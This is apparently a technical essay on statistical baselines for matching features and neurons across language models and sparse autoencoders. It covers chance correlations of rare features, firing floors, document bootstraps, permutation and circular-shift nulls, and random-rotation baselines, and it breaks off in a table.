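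The two firing counts need not be equal for a chance overlap to produce a sizeable correlation. A unit that fires ten times has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with a candidate that fires only once, if that firing happens to coincide with one of the ten. Candidates that fire often are much less of a problem, because the correlation between two on/off features cannot exceed $\sqrt{k/k'}$, where $k$ is the smaller firing count and $k'$ is the larger. A candidate that fires 100,000 times can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.01 with the unit that fires ten times.

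### Bursts and extreme activations

Firings often come in bursts. A feature for chess notation may fire ten times in one article and nowhere else. Suppose the million tokens consist of 1,000 documents of equal length, and each feature's ten firings all fall at random positions within one document. The mean number of chance co-firings per pair is still 0.0001, but the co-firings are concentrated in fewer pairs. About 33 candidates have their burst in the same document as our unit, and about 12% of units have at least one candidate with two or more co-firings, which gives a correlation of at least 0.2. Without bursts, only 0.013% of units would have such a candidate.

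Strong chance matches are more common if the ten firings are on consecutive tokens, because such a run carries hardly more information than a single firing. Two runs may not overlap at all, but when they do, they often overlap by a lot. About 30% of units would then have a chance match of at least 0.5, and 20% would have one of at least 0.7.

A small number of documents can also make different features indistinguishable. If the only Welsh document in a sample is also its only document about chess, a feature for Welsh and a feature for chess may fire on many of the same tokens. Adding more tokens from that document won't separate them, but adding a chess document in another language would.

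Real activations also vary in strength, and the Pearson correlation weights large ones heavily. For rare features, it is approximately $\sum_t a_t b_t/\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2\,\sum_t b_t^2}$. Suppose two features each fire ten times, nine times with an activation of 1 and once with an activation of 10. If the two large activations fall on the same token, the correlation is $100/109 \approx 0.92$, even if none of the other eighteen firings coincide. The effective number of firings is roughly $(\sum_t a_t^2)^2/\sum_t a_t^4$, which is 1.2 here. These features therefore behave almost like features that fire once, and about 3% of units would have such a match among 32,768 candidates.

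Some extreme activations occur at predictable positions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the activation vector at the first position of a sequence is 9 times as long as the median one in Pythia-70m and 34 times as long in GPT-2. They keep that position and have not tested whether dropping it changes their results. For example, if the activations of two otherwise unrelated units both jumped by 9 standard deviations on the first of every 128 tokens, their correlation would be about 0.39. With a jump of 34 standard deviations, it would be 0.90. Using more text would not reduce either correlation, as with any fluctuation that all units share. The simplest remedy is to leave out the first position.

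### Real matches that noise hides

Small counts also cause true matches to be missed. Suppose two true counterparts have a correlation of 0.8, each fires about ten times in the sample, and a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7. The measured correlation falls below 0.7 in about one sample in six. With a hundred firings each, this happens in well under 1% of samples. With an average of one firing each, 45% of samples contain no co-firing, so the pair looks unrelated.

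In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) show how this can make features look specific to one network. They trained a single dictionary for four language models and counted a feature as used by a model if it fired on at least 0.1% of that model's tokens. In a window of 20,000 tokens, that cutoff is only 20 firings. When they enlarged the window to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the features that had seemed specific to one model still did. Another 36% were shared, and 42% fell below the cutoff in all four models. By contrast, 92% of the features that all four models had seemed to use kept that status.

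Some rare features do lack a counterpart, so noise in the evaluation text does not explain the whole difference between rare and common features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that features which fail to reappear under a new random seed fire less often on average. It compares features by their decoder directions, which don't depend on the evaluation text.

### Minimum firing counts

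The most common remedy is to drop features that fire too rarely. If every feature on both sides fires at least $f$ times, a single coincidence between on/off features cannot produce a correlation above $1/f$. Ognev and colleagues require at least 10 firings from both features when they match separately trained dictionaries, which limits the correlation from a single coincidence to 0.1. Lim and colleagues require 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, which limits it to 0.01. The minimum has to apply to the candidates as well as to the units being matched, because a candidate that fires only once could otherwise exceed the limit through a single coincidence.

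Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, correlate features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small and warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten co-firings may be spurious. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of feature pairs had ten or fewer co-firings in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. A low number of co-firings is a problem only when a high correlation is based on it. Two features that fire 1,000 times each and never together are clearly different. In the ten-firing example, the expected number of candidates with three chance co-firings is about three in a billion, so requiring even three co-firings in three different documents would be very strict.

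A firing floor also changes which features are counted in the match rate. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with 64, 128 or 256 active features per token and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other seeds with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. With 256 active features, only 21.4% of the dictionary passed the floor, and the stable share was 3.4% of all features but about 16% of those that passed. With 64 active features, 97.3% passed, so excluding the rest hardly changed the stable share.

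*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) also excludes many features. It requires at least 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens, and each feature must still fire on at least 90% of its examples after they are shortened. Together the two filters removed 35% of features on average in its smaller dictionaries. In the GemmaScope SAEs, they removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. A result for the remaining 21% may not hold for the whole dictionary. Rare features also tend to be less reproducible, so requiring more activations will usually raise the match rate even if it removes no chance matches. It's best to report the match rate both as a share of all features and as a share of those that pass the filters.

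### More text, targeted text and on/off measures

Using more text keeps rare features in the comparison and lowers their chance level faster than the Gaussian formula predicts. Features that fire ten times in a million tokens fire about 1,000 times in 100 million, where the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates usually has two co-firings and a correlation of 0.002. The chance level therefore falls fiftyfold between one million and 100 million tokens, while the formula predicts a tenfold drop. More text also takes more computing time, which led Balcells and colleagues to settle on 10 million tokens. They report that using 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. This suggests that the correlation of a typical pair is stable, but best matches could still change. Each feature has 24,576 candidates, and a dozen of them could change by 0.1 without pushing the average above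 0.00019.

An easier option is to collect text on which the rare feature fires, but this can inflate correlations. Suppose a feature in network A fires on ten tokens of a corpus, and a more general feature in network B fires on the same ten and on 990 others. Their correlation over the whole corpus is 0.1. If the researcher selects passages because A's feature fires there, most of the 990 other firings are missing and the correlation can be close to 1. The sample should therefore also include text on which B's feature fires, weighted so that each kind of text counts as much as it does in the corpus.

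On/off measures reduce the problem of extreme activations because they ignore how strongly a feature fires once it counts as on. Balcells and colleagues use several measures, including Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If two features each fire on ten tokens and share only one, their similarity is $1/19 \approx 0.05$, however strong the activations are. But two features that fire once, on the same token, still have a similarity of 1. Extreme activations can also still affect the result if the cutoff for "on" depends on the maximum. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when it reaches 20% of its maximum activation. In the earlier example, with nine activations of 1 and one of 10, this cutoff would discard the nine and leave a feature that fires once, so the one extreme value would again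 decide the result.

Replacing activations with their ranks gives nearly the same result as an on/off measure, because almost all tokens tie at zero and the few others get ranks near the top. Ranks are more useful among a feature's strongest activations. Ognev and colleagues take the 50 tokens that activate a feature most in each model and count how many coincide. For two models and 100,000 tokens, the expected chance overlap is $50\cdot 50/100{,}000 = 0.025$, which is $kk'/n$ again. The best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would typically share 2 of the 50, whereas features matched by correlation across the separately trained dictionaries had a median overlap of 15.

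### Resampling whole documents

None of these remedies shows how uncertain a particular similarity is. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, estimate this by treating documents, instead of tokens, as the independent observations. For features $j$ and $k$ with activations $h_j$ and $h_k$, and with a bar for the average, their activation similarity is

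$$\rho = \overline{h_j h_k}\;\Big/\;\sqrt{\overline{h_j^2}\cdot\overline{h_k^2}}$$

$\rho$ is the Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The two are almost equal for rare features but differ for frequent ones. For example, two unrelated on/off features that each fire on a quarter of tokens have a $\rho$ of 0.25 and a Pearson correlation of 0.

Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. A transport plan then sets what fraction of each feature's weight in one dictionary goes to each feature in the other, favouring similar pairs rather than picking a single best match. Every feature in the second dictionary must receive exactly its own weight in total.

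To get confidence intervals, Suvorikova and colleagues use a document bootstrap:

1. For each document, average $h_j^2$, $h_k^2$ and $h_j h_k$ over its tokens.
2. From $N$ documents, draw $N$ at random with replacement, using the same draw for every dictionary.
3. Recompute the weights, similarities and transport plan.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and use the spread of the results to set the intervals.

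The bootstrap resamples whole documents, so it doesn't count a burst of ten firings in one document as ten independent pieces of evidence. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the intervals have the right coverage as the number of documents grows, provided the dictionaries and the list of quantities are fixed.

The paper's detailed experiment uses children's stories about animals and about families to compare SAEs with 64 features, trained from different seeds on a very small language model, TinyStories-1M. The researchers selected the ten features that contributed most to the difference between the two topics on half of the documents, then measured them on the other half. There, the ten contributions added up to 17% of the total difference, and all ten confidence intervals excluded zero. In one pair, both features respond to words like "mom" and "dad". On 384 held-out family stories, 98.75%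 of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight, so whether the two count as a match depends on which feature the comparison starts from.

All 64 of these features were active in at least 435 of the 768 documents on each topic, so the experiment doesn't test the method on rare features, where small counts would make it less reliable. The same group tested this problem in a simulation. When no single type of document had much influence, the 95% intervals contained the true values in 94.5% to 95.5% of samples. The group then added an influential type of document that appears with a probability of 0.005. With 64 documents, 145 of 200 samples included none of this type, and the intervals missed the true value in all 145. Coverage was 27.5% with 64 documents, 72% with 256, 92.5% with 1,024 and 93.5% with 4,096.

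The bootstrap can only reuse documents that are already in the sample. If a feature fires in one document out of a thousand, a sample needs about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including one where it fires. If two of the once-firing features from the first row of the table coincide by chance, their similarity is exactly 1 in every resample that includes the document and undefined in the rest, so the interval has no width and the match wrongly looks certain. The bootstrap works better when two features each fire ten times, in ten different documents, and share one of those documents. About 37% of resamples then omit the shared document and give a similarity of zero, which shows that the match depends on one document. Resampling therefore works best together with a minimum number of documents in which each feature must fire. It also doesn't account for the search over candidates, which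 needs its own correction.

### When directions and activations disagree

Decoder directions avoid the problem of small evaluation samples, at least for two SAEs fitted to the same model. Lim and colleagues train most of their SAEs on a billion tokens. In that much text, a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about 10,000 times, so its direction can be well determined even if the feature fires only ten times in the evaluation text.

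But decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree completely, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions that reconstruct the model's activations exactly. In the first, the activations all lie along one direction and vary only in size. One feature fires when the size is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2. They have the same decoder direction, so their cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second, the activations always have equal components along two perpendicular directions, and each feature represents one of these directions. The features' cosine is 0, but their activations are identical, so their activation similarity is 1.

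Two features can be similar by either measure and still affect the model's output differently. Suvorikova and colleagues also show that two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects, to a first approximation, if the rest of the model responds only to the small difference between them and not to the part they share.

In practice, decoder cosine and activation similarity often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and finds a high correlation between the two measures at the cosines relevant to its experiments. Lim and colleagues match features by decoder cosine and then correlate their activations. For stable features, the median correlation was 0.90 with 64 or 128 active features per token. It was at most 0.03 for the second-best match and for random features that fire equally often. Because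 they did not select matches for high correlation, the 0.90 does not come from keeping the best of many noisy correlations. However, it covers only features above their minimum of 100 firings.

In the small dictionaries of Suvorikova and colleagues, about 1% of features have a match by decoder cosine at a threshold of 0.7, compared with about 30% by activation similarity. Not subtracting the mean activations probably raises the second figure somewhat, because these features fire on a quarter of tokens on average. For rare features in two SAEs of the same model, it seems best to choose matches by decoder cosine and then check them on text where either feature fires. For two different models, decoder cosines are of little use, and the number of separate documents in which both features fire limits how strong the evidence for a match between rare features can be.

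## Shuffling the inputs, and why token order matters

The formulas for chance similarity rest on simple models of how units behave, such as normally distributed activations or features that are only ever on or off. A researcher can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the chance level on the real activations, after breaking the link between the two networks' inputs. This is the input-permutation null:

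1. Run the same $N$ tokens through networks A and B and store the activations in two tables, with one row per token and one column per unit.
2. Put the rows of B's table in a random order. Every unit of B gets the same permutation.
3. Recompute the similarity of every unit of A to every unit of B.
4. Repeat the whole matching procedure, including any choice of layers, any one-to-one pairing and any threshold.
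5. Record the resulting best-match similarities, match rate or number of matches.
6. Go back to step 2 with a new permutation, as often as the computing budget allows.

After step 2, A's activations on a sentence about chess may be paired with B's activations on a line of Python. Each unit keeps the same set of activations, so a feature that fires ten times, once with an extreme value, still does. The null therefore includes chance coincidences between rare features without having to model them explicitly. Moving whole rows together also preserves the correlations within each network.

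The shuffle deliberately destroys the correspondence between the two networks' inputs. It also destroys the order of B's tokens, and this side effect causes most of the problems with this null.

Giving each unit of B its own permutation would be a mistake because it would turn near-copies of the same unit into independent candidates. This would usually raise the chance level of a single unit's best match only slightly, but it could change a count of one-to-one or mutual matches much more, because that count depends on how units compete for the same partners.

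### The Rosetta Neuron scaling study

Dravid and colleagues use this null to study how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They call two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's best match. For language, they cover four families of models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. They pair models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and correlate all their neurons over about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then fit the number of matches as a power of the number of neurons.

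The fitted exponents are between 0.5 and 0.7. A pair of models with fifty times as many neurons would have about 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the matched share would fall to between a seventh and a third of its earlier value. The fits have an $R^2$ of around 0.99, although each curve has only three to six points. Matching image-generating diffusion models with three families of vision models, over 50,000 generated images, gives exponents in the same range. A fourth vision family, DINOv3, shows no clear trend.

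The exponents also stay below 1 under looser and stricter matching rules. Accepting neurons that are among each other's top few matches, instead of only the best, gives more pairs but similar exponents. Counting only neurons that have counterparts in two other model families also gives similar exponents. For one pair of models, the researchers varied the amount of text from a thousand to 100 million tokens and found that the set of matches became steadily more stable with more text. They chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation.

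To explain the exponents, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which a limited number of neurons represent many features. The most important features each have a neuron nearly to themselves, while the rest share neurons in ways that differ from network to network. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of well-isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ for $N$ neurons. The observed exponents would correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

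In this model, a neuron counts as a Rosetta Neuron only if its main feature contributes more variance than everything else combined. Two such neurons with the same main feature have a correlation above 0.5. The rule the researchers apply to real networks has no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match with a correlation of 0.05. Without controls, a count of mutual best matches could therefore include any number of meaningless pairs.

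The study has two controls. In the input permutation control, the researchers freely shuffle all of one trained model's token positions and repeat the matching, with three random permutations at each model size. The number of matches falls to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grows systematically with model size. It is probably this low because correlated neurons tend to share the same best match, which leaves few mutual pairs. The other control repeats the procedure on untrained networks with the usual random initial weights for each architecture, using three random seeds. It also gives very few matches and no trend.

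The untrained control shows that architecture and shared inputs do not produce the growth by themselves, since untrained networks still receive the same tokens in the same positions. The permuted networks keep the activation distributions and internal correlations they got from training, so they test whether those properties are enough. Neither control supports the idea that larger models have more matches simply because they have more candidates.

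Each of the three permutations requires a new set of correlations, and the original matching took between 30 minutes and 24 hours per pair of models on eight GPUs. Three permutations are enough to estimate a count, since each one searches for a match to every neuron, but they are far too few to produce a small p-value.

### When tokens are not exchangeable

Comparing the real pairing with random ones is fair if the real pairing would be no different from any other were the networks unrelated. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) state it for their permutation method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and warn that grouped samples need restricted permutations that preserve the dependence within groups. Their main experiment uses 1,024 separate image-text pairs, for which a free shuffle seems reasonable.

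In running text, however, nearby tokens tend to be related. A unit that responds to legal language may stay active for hundreds of tokens in a row. A free shuffle scatters those activations one by one among recipes and football reports, a pattern no real corpus would produce.

The consequence is a null that is too narrow. Take two unrelated units whose activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho_a(k)$ be the correlation between the first unit's activation on a token and its own activation $k$ tokens later. Define $\rho_b(k)$ in the same way for the second unit. The correlation of the two units is approximately $r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_t b_t$. Squaring this gives one term, $a_s a_t b_s b_t$, for each pair of tokens $s$ and $t$. Because the units are unrelated, that term averages $\rho_a(|s-t|)\,\rho_b(|s-t|)$. Adding up all the terms gives

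$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_a(k)\,\rho_b(k)\right]$$

Independent tokens would give $1/N$. The effective sample size is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_a(k)\,\rho_b(k)}$$

Suppose each unit's autocorrelation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 at a distance of two, and so on. The products of the two units' autocorrelations are then 0.81, 0.81² and so on, and the denominator is 9.5. Ten million tokens are therefore equivalent to about 1.05 million independent ones, and the best chance correlation among 98,304 candidates is about 0.004. With a free shuffle, it would be 0.0013.

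The two units' autocorrelations are multiplied together, so they have no effect unless both units are autocorrelated. Shuffling only one network is therefore enough to spoil the estimate. It makes $\rho_b(k)$ nearly zero at every distance, so the shuffled correlations have a variance of $1/N$ however slowly the original activations changed.

In this example, both chance levels are too low to matter for a threshold of 0.5. Dependence that lasts for a whole document is more serious. Suppose that half of each unit's variance comes from a level that is constant within a document, for example because the unit responds to the document's topic, and that the documents are 1,000 tokens long. The denominator is then $1 + 999 \cdot 0.5^2 \approx 251$, so a sample of 100 documents has 100,000 tokens but an effective sample size of about 400. The best of 98,304 unrelated candidates would reach a correlation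 of about 0.21, compared with 0.013 under a free shuffle. A researcher who relied on the shuffle might consider 0.1 a very safe threshold, although more than 2,000 unrelated candidates would exceed it for a typical unit. Sampling more documents would lower the chance level. Using longer documents would barely change it, because the effective sample size of 100 such documents can never exceed 400.

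The Rosetta Neuron count is less sensitive to this problem than a match rate based on a threshold. If dependence between tokens made every chance correlation three times as large, the ranking of candidates would stay the same, and so would the mutual best matches. But real neurons differ in how long they stay active, so the free shuffle changes some correlations more than others. Shuffling whole documents instead of individual tokens would show whether the figure of 20 to 100 still holds.

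Researchers who study brain recordings have dealt with this problem for longer, because their signals are usually very smooth. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs eight features of speech from the electrical brain activity (EEG) of 121 people listening to a story. In five-second windows, one of the highest correlations is for the speech signal's loudness curve filtered to between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which carries hardly any information about what the speaker said.

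Such a narrow band leaves a nearly pure wave, with about five cycles per window. Two waves of the same frequency but unrelated timing typically have a correlation of around 0.7 in absolute value. Shuffling the 40 samples in the window would turn one of the waves into noise, and the typical chance correlation would then appear to be only 0.16. Geirnaert and colleagues stress that different ways of randomising the data test different null hypotheses. They recommend misalignment, which compares the response with the wrong stretch of the stimulus.

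### Which structure to keep

For language models, permuting whole documents is the closest thing to misalignment. Several other restricted shuffles are possible, and each keeps a different part of what two unrelated units might have in common.

| Shuffle | What survives besides each unit's activations and the correlations within each network | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle of tokens | Nothing | Are the units more similar than they would be if token order did not matter? |
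| Whole documents | Runs of activity within a document | Do the units respond to the same content, beyond both being slow to change? |
| Circular shift | Almost the entire order of the sequence | Does the similarity depend on the exact alignment? |
| Same position in other documents | Dependence on position | Do the units share more than a response to position? |
| Same token elsewhere | Dependence on the current token | Do the units share a response to context? |

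Permuting whole documents is probably the best default for text. If documents differ in length, the researcher can cut them into sequences of equal length or exchange only those of similar length. Equal lengths also keep every token at its original position in the sequence, which matters for units that react to the start of a sequence. In the earlier example, two otherwise unrelated units have a correlation of about 0.39 because both jump on the first of every 128 tokens. Shuffling tokens freely puts their chance correlation near zero, so they look like a match. If the researcher permutes whole 128-token sequences instead, the chance correlation is also about 0.39, and the units no longer look more similar than chance.

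A circular shift moves B's rows along by the same number of tokens, and rows that fall off the end return at the start. It suits a single long recording and doesn't require dividing the data into documents. But it doesn't account for the effect of position, because only shifts by a multiple of 128 line up the jumps again. Fewer than one shift in a hundred therefore reaches 0.39, and the two units again look significantly related.

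A position-preserving shuffle swaps B's activations between sequences at the same token position, for example the seventeenth. Shuffling each position separately breaks up runs of activity, so it has the same problem with autocorrelation as a free shuffle. Permuting whole sequences of equal length avoids this, so shuffling each position separately is mainly useful for measuring how much of a similarity comes from position alone.

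Shuffling within a token type exchanges B's activations among occurrences of the same token, such as one "bank" and another. Suppose that the current token accounts for 60% of the variance of two units, in the same way for both, and context accounts for the rest. If their correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6 under this shuffle, the difference of 0.2 comes from context. Since context makes up 40% of each unit's variance, the context-dependent parts have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation had stayed at 0.8, the units would have nothing in common beyond their response to single tokens. Two units that both respond to the word "bank" would still correspond, but the result would rule out the claim that both distinguish river banks from financial ones. A token that occurs only once keeps its real pairing, so this shuffle works poorly for rare words.

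Even whole documents are not fully exchangeable if a corpus mixes different kinds of text. About 12% of the Pile tokens in the Rosetta Neuron study are code. Suppose that a unit in A fires on a random half of all code tokens, a unit in B fires on another random half, and neither fires elsewhere. Their correlation is about 0.47, even though they are unrelated within code. Permuting documents across the whole corpus gives a chance correlation near zero, which is the right baseline for testing whether both units respond to code. Testing whether they respond to the same thing in code requires permuting code only with code, which leaves the chance correlation at 0.47.

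Most of these restrictions raise the chance level and make any match that still exceeds it more specific. But like the free shuffle, none of them can distinguish a shared neuron from shared information.

### Repeating the search inside the null

However the inputs are shuffled, the null must include every choice the researcher made to get the reported number. Gröger and colleagues examine this for measures that compare entire layers rather than single units. One is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities between inputs in two layers. Another is neighbour overlap, which finds the $k$ inputs with the closest activation vectors to each input in each layer and measures how many of them the two layers share.

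Between unrelated layers, neighbour overlap averages $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, which is about 1% for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs in the main experiment. By contrast, the chance level of CKA grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. CKA adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of units, and each pair contributes about $1/(n-1)$ even if the layers are unrelated.

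To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues permute the inputs of one network many times (200 in their simulations) and find the threshold $\tau$ that at most 5% of unrelated comparisons should exceed. They then rescale the observed similarity $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

$s_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, usually 1. An observed similarity of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 gives a calibrated score of 0.14, and a perfect similarity stays at 1.

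The procedure changes if the researcher compares every layer of A with every layer of B and reports the best pair. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs. Even if the networks are unrelated, about 29 pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds, so testing the best pair against its own threshold would be far too lenient. Gröger and colleagues apply each permutation to all layers of B, recompute all pairs, and record the maximum. They set the threshold from these maxima. As with units, using the same permutation for every layer matters because neighbouring layers are similar, so 576 pairs offer fewer than 576 separate chances of a high score.

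In a test on random data with no relationship between the networks, the highest raw CKA was greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Calibrating each pair separately still left an increase with depth, but calibrating the maximum removed it.

The correction changes the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable networks develop increasingly similar representations, even across images and text. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the capability of the language model falls from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stays near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other and not on their overall geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues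 (2026) use the same calibration but dispute this conclusion. They connect all the inputs in a tree with the shortest possible total distance and find that agreement between trees also grows, as long as they compare only which inputs are linked and ignore the distances. A good null can therefore remove chance similarity, but it does not settle which kind of similarity to measure.

When matching units, researchers have to search all candidates again after each permutation to find the new maximum. If they also pick the best of several layers, similarity measures or thresholds, they have to repeat those choices each time too.

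*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) combines this procedure with circular shifts. It compares 14 models trained on EEG with one another and with vision and language models, using recordings of six people watching three hours of a television series. Waehner and colleagues point out that a free permutation would destroy the smoothness of the recordings and make the baseline too low, so they rotate one network's sequence of time windows against the other's. They apply the same rotation to every layer and retake the maximum over layer pairs for each shift. The shared grid has 1,080 ten-second windows, so they can try all 1,079 nonzero shifts.

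Among EEG models from different families, similarity exceeded the shifted baseline at the 5% level in all 78 comparisons by neighbour overlap and in 75 of the 78 by CKA. The baseline mattered more in comparisons with vision models. For the EEG model FEMBA and the vision model DINOv2, raw neighbour overlap increased with the size of the EEG model, but the shifted baseline increased at a similar rate. Almost all of these pairs were still more similar than chance. The apparent growth occurred because larger models were more sensitive to slow changes over time, and it would have been mistaken for convergence if the baseline had been a free shuffle.

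Circular shifts also have weaknesses. They rely on the recording having roughly the same statistical properties throughout, which may not hold if participants get tired, for example. When the data are smooth, neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result, so 1,079 shifts are equivalent to fewer than 1,079 independent draws. Shifting by a single window may also preserve some of the real correspondence, which makes the baseline slightly too high.

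Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply circular shifts to dictionary features in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They train SAEs on three models that process video, audio and text together, and select 184 to 190 features per model that align with brain scans of people watching *Friends*. They match these features one to one between each pair of models, using 13,383 time points. The matched features have average absolute correlations of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.51 for the three pairs, about 13 to 14 times the largest value from any circular shift. The reported p-value of 1/12,045 implies they used about 90% of the possible shifts, presumably leaving out the shortest.

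A fair version of this test redoes the pairing at every shift. For roughly normal activations, the best of 185 unrelated candidates has an absolute correlation three to four times that of a random pair. A baseline computed without redoing the pairing would therefore be too low by a factor of about four, which is well short of 13 and not enough to change the outcome here.

How the features were selected is a bigger limitation. They all follow the same brain responses, and two features that each correlate at 0.5 with the same response would correlate at about 0.25 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. Shifting one model's features after the selection removes this shared signal from the null. The result is therefore good evidence that the selected features respond to the same moments in the programme, but weak evidence of how many features would match without the selection.

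### Shuffling feature columns does nothing

A 2025 study of multilingual SAEs lists another shuffled baseline, which reorders the feature columns of one dictionary before matching. Unlike an input permutation, this shuffle moves columns instead of rows, and it cannot change an optimal match.

The similarities form a table $S$, with a row for each feature of A and a column for each feature of B. Reordering B's features reorders the columns of $S$ but keeps every number in its row. In the table of invented correlations near the start, A1's best match is B3, at 0.21. If B3 moves to the first column, it is still A1's best match, at 0.21. Mutual nearest neighbours stay the same for the same reason.

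One-to-one matching also gives the same answer after the shuffle. Suppose the original matching pairs feature $i$ with column $\sigma(i)$, for a total similarity of $\sum_i S_{i\sigma(i)}$, and the shuffle moves column $j$ to position $\pi(j)$. Pairing feature $i$ with position $\pi(\sigma(i))$ then selects the same numbers. Every matching before the shuffle has a counterpart afterwards with the same total, so the highest total is the same. The pairs could differ only if there are ties or if an approximate algorithm works through the columns in order.

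If a study reports that similarity falls after a column shuffle, the code must be doing something other than shuffling the columns and then matching. It may choose the matches first and shuffle afterwards, which gives the similarity of random pairs. It may pair features by index, such as feature 17 with feature 17, without searching for matches. It may also shuffle the activations within each column, which is an input permutation. These procedures give very different chance levels, so a reader needs to know which one the researchers ran. A column shuffle before matching is still useful for checking software, because any change in the matched similarities indicates a bug or an order-dependent algorithm.

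## The random-rotation baseline and excess correlation

Shuffling the inputs can't show whether two networks that respond to the same inputs also divide the information among their neurons in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues test this by finding each neuron's best match among another model's neurons, then its best match among random mixtures of those neurons. If the mixtures match it just as well, there is nothing special about the individual neurons.

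Their main models are five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random seeds, each with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They correlate every neuron of one copy with every neuron of the other four, in all layers, over 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile. They leave out padding, newlines and the beginning-of-sequence token.

For the baseline, they arrange one layer's activations in a table $V$ with one row per neuron, and multiply it by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $R$ of independent, normally distributed random numbers. Each row of $RV$ is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, with random weights. If $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ one with a mixture, the *excess correlation* of neuron $i$ is

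$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of the four other models. A neuron with best matches of 0.82, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.85 and a baseline of 0.20 in each model has an excess of 0.60.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and say that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) qualify, although the paper gives 1.23% elsewhere. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These two models have the same number of neurons, so one explanation the paper considers, that larger models have fewer universal neurons, can't alone account for the difference between them.

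The matches are fairly consistent across seeds. The average neuron's best-match correlation is only 0.049 higher in the most favourable of the four models than in the least favourable one, and for universal neurons the gap is 0.105. Many universal neurons also have a simple interpretation. For example, 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Some universal neurons are near-duplicates, so the 1,253 universal neurons do not represent 1,253 different functions.

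### What determines the baseline

The baseline is different for every neuron. It depends on how well the other layer predicts the neuron and on how much of that layer's variance the prediction uses.

Let $v$ be the activations of a neuron in A. Split the activity of a layer in B into its principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. Component $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the layer's variance and has a correlation of $r_k$ with $v$. The best linear prediction of $v$ from the whole layer then has a correlation of $R$ with $v$, where $R^2 = \sum_k r_k^2$. A random mixture gives each component an independent normal weight $g_k$, so its correlation with $v$ is

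$$\bar\rho = \frac{\sum_k g_k \sqrt{p_k}\, r_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2\, p_k}}$$

If many components contribute, the denominator is close to 1, and the average of $\bar\rho^2$ is approximately $\sum_k p_k r_k^2$, the average of the squared correlations weighted by each component's share of the layer's variance.

If the variance is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, this average is $R^2/d$, and a single mixture typically has a correlation of about $R/\sqrt{d}$ with the neuron. If the neuron depends on the components in proportion to their variance, the same formulas hold with the effective dimension in place of $d$. The search picks the best of thousands of mixtures. The table gives the correlation that one in 4,096 mixtures would exceed when the variance is evenly spread.

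| Dimensions used by the layer | $R$ = 0.5 | $R$ = 0.8 | $R$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
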